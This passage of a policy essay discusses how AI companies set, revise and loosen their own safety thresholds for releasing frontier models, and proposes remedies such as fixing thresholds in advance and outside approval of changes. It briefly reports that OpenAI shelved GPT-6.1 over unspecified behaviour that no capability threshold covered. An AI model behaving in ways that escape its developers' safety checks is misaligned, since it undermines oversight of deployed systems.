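The main criticism of these decisions is that the companies write the thresholds, run most of the tests, judge the results and can change the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public.

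The rules have become looser in places. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, but OpenAI must announce the change and conclude that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

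The companies have a reasonable defence, because they know their models best and some early thresholds turned out to be vague or badly placed. Refusing to revise those thresholds would also be a mistake. The companies have sometimes used their discretion to be more cautious than the rules required. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without having to, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 over behaviour that no capability threshold covered.

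But the same discretion would have allowed the opposite decisions, and the incentives favour release. In the example, society breaks even if protections prevent 97.5% of the loss, while a company that bears only a tenth of the loss breaks even at 75%. Outsiders hear when a company says its model has crossed a threshold, but they have no comparable way to notice when the company has moved a threshold out of the model's reach.

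Some remedies don't need a new law. A company can set its thresholds before it sees a model's results, apply any revision only to later models, and publish the current model's results under both the old and new definitions. An outside body could approve changes that weaken a requirement. These steps would make it visible when a company loosens its requirements, though they wouldn't prevent it.

Amodei accepts much of the criticism, since he argues that voluntary commitments are not enough and that regulators should be able to block a release. The remaining question is who would write the thresholds in the law. Regulators will need the companies' knowledge to write them well, but they will also need their own testers, with their own access to the models, to avoid simply adopting the companies' answers.
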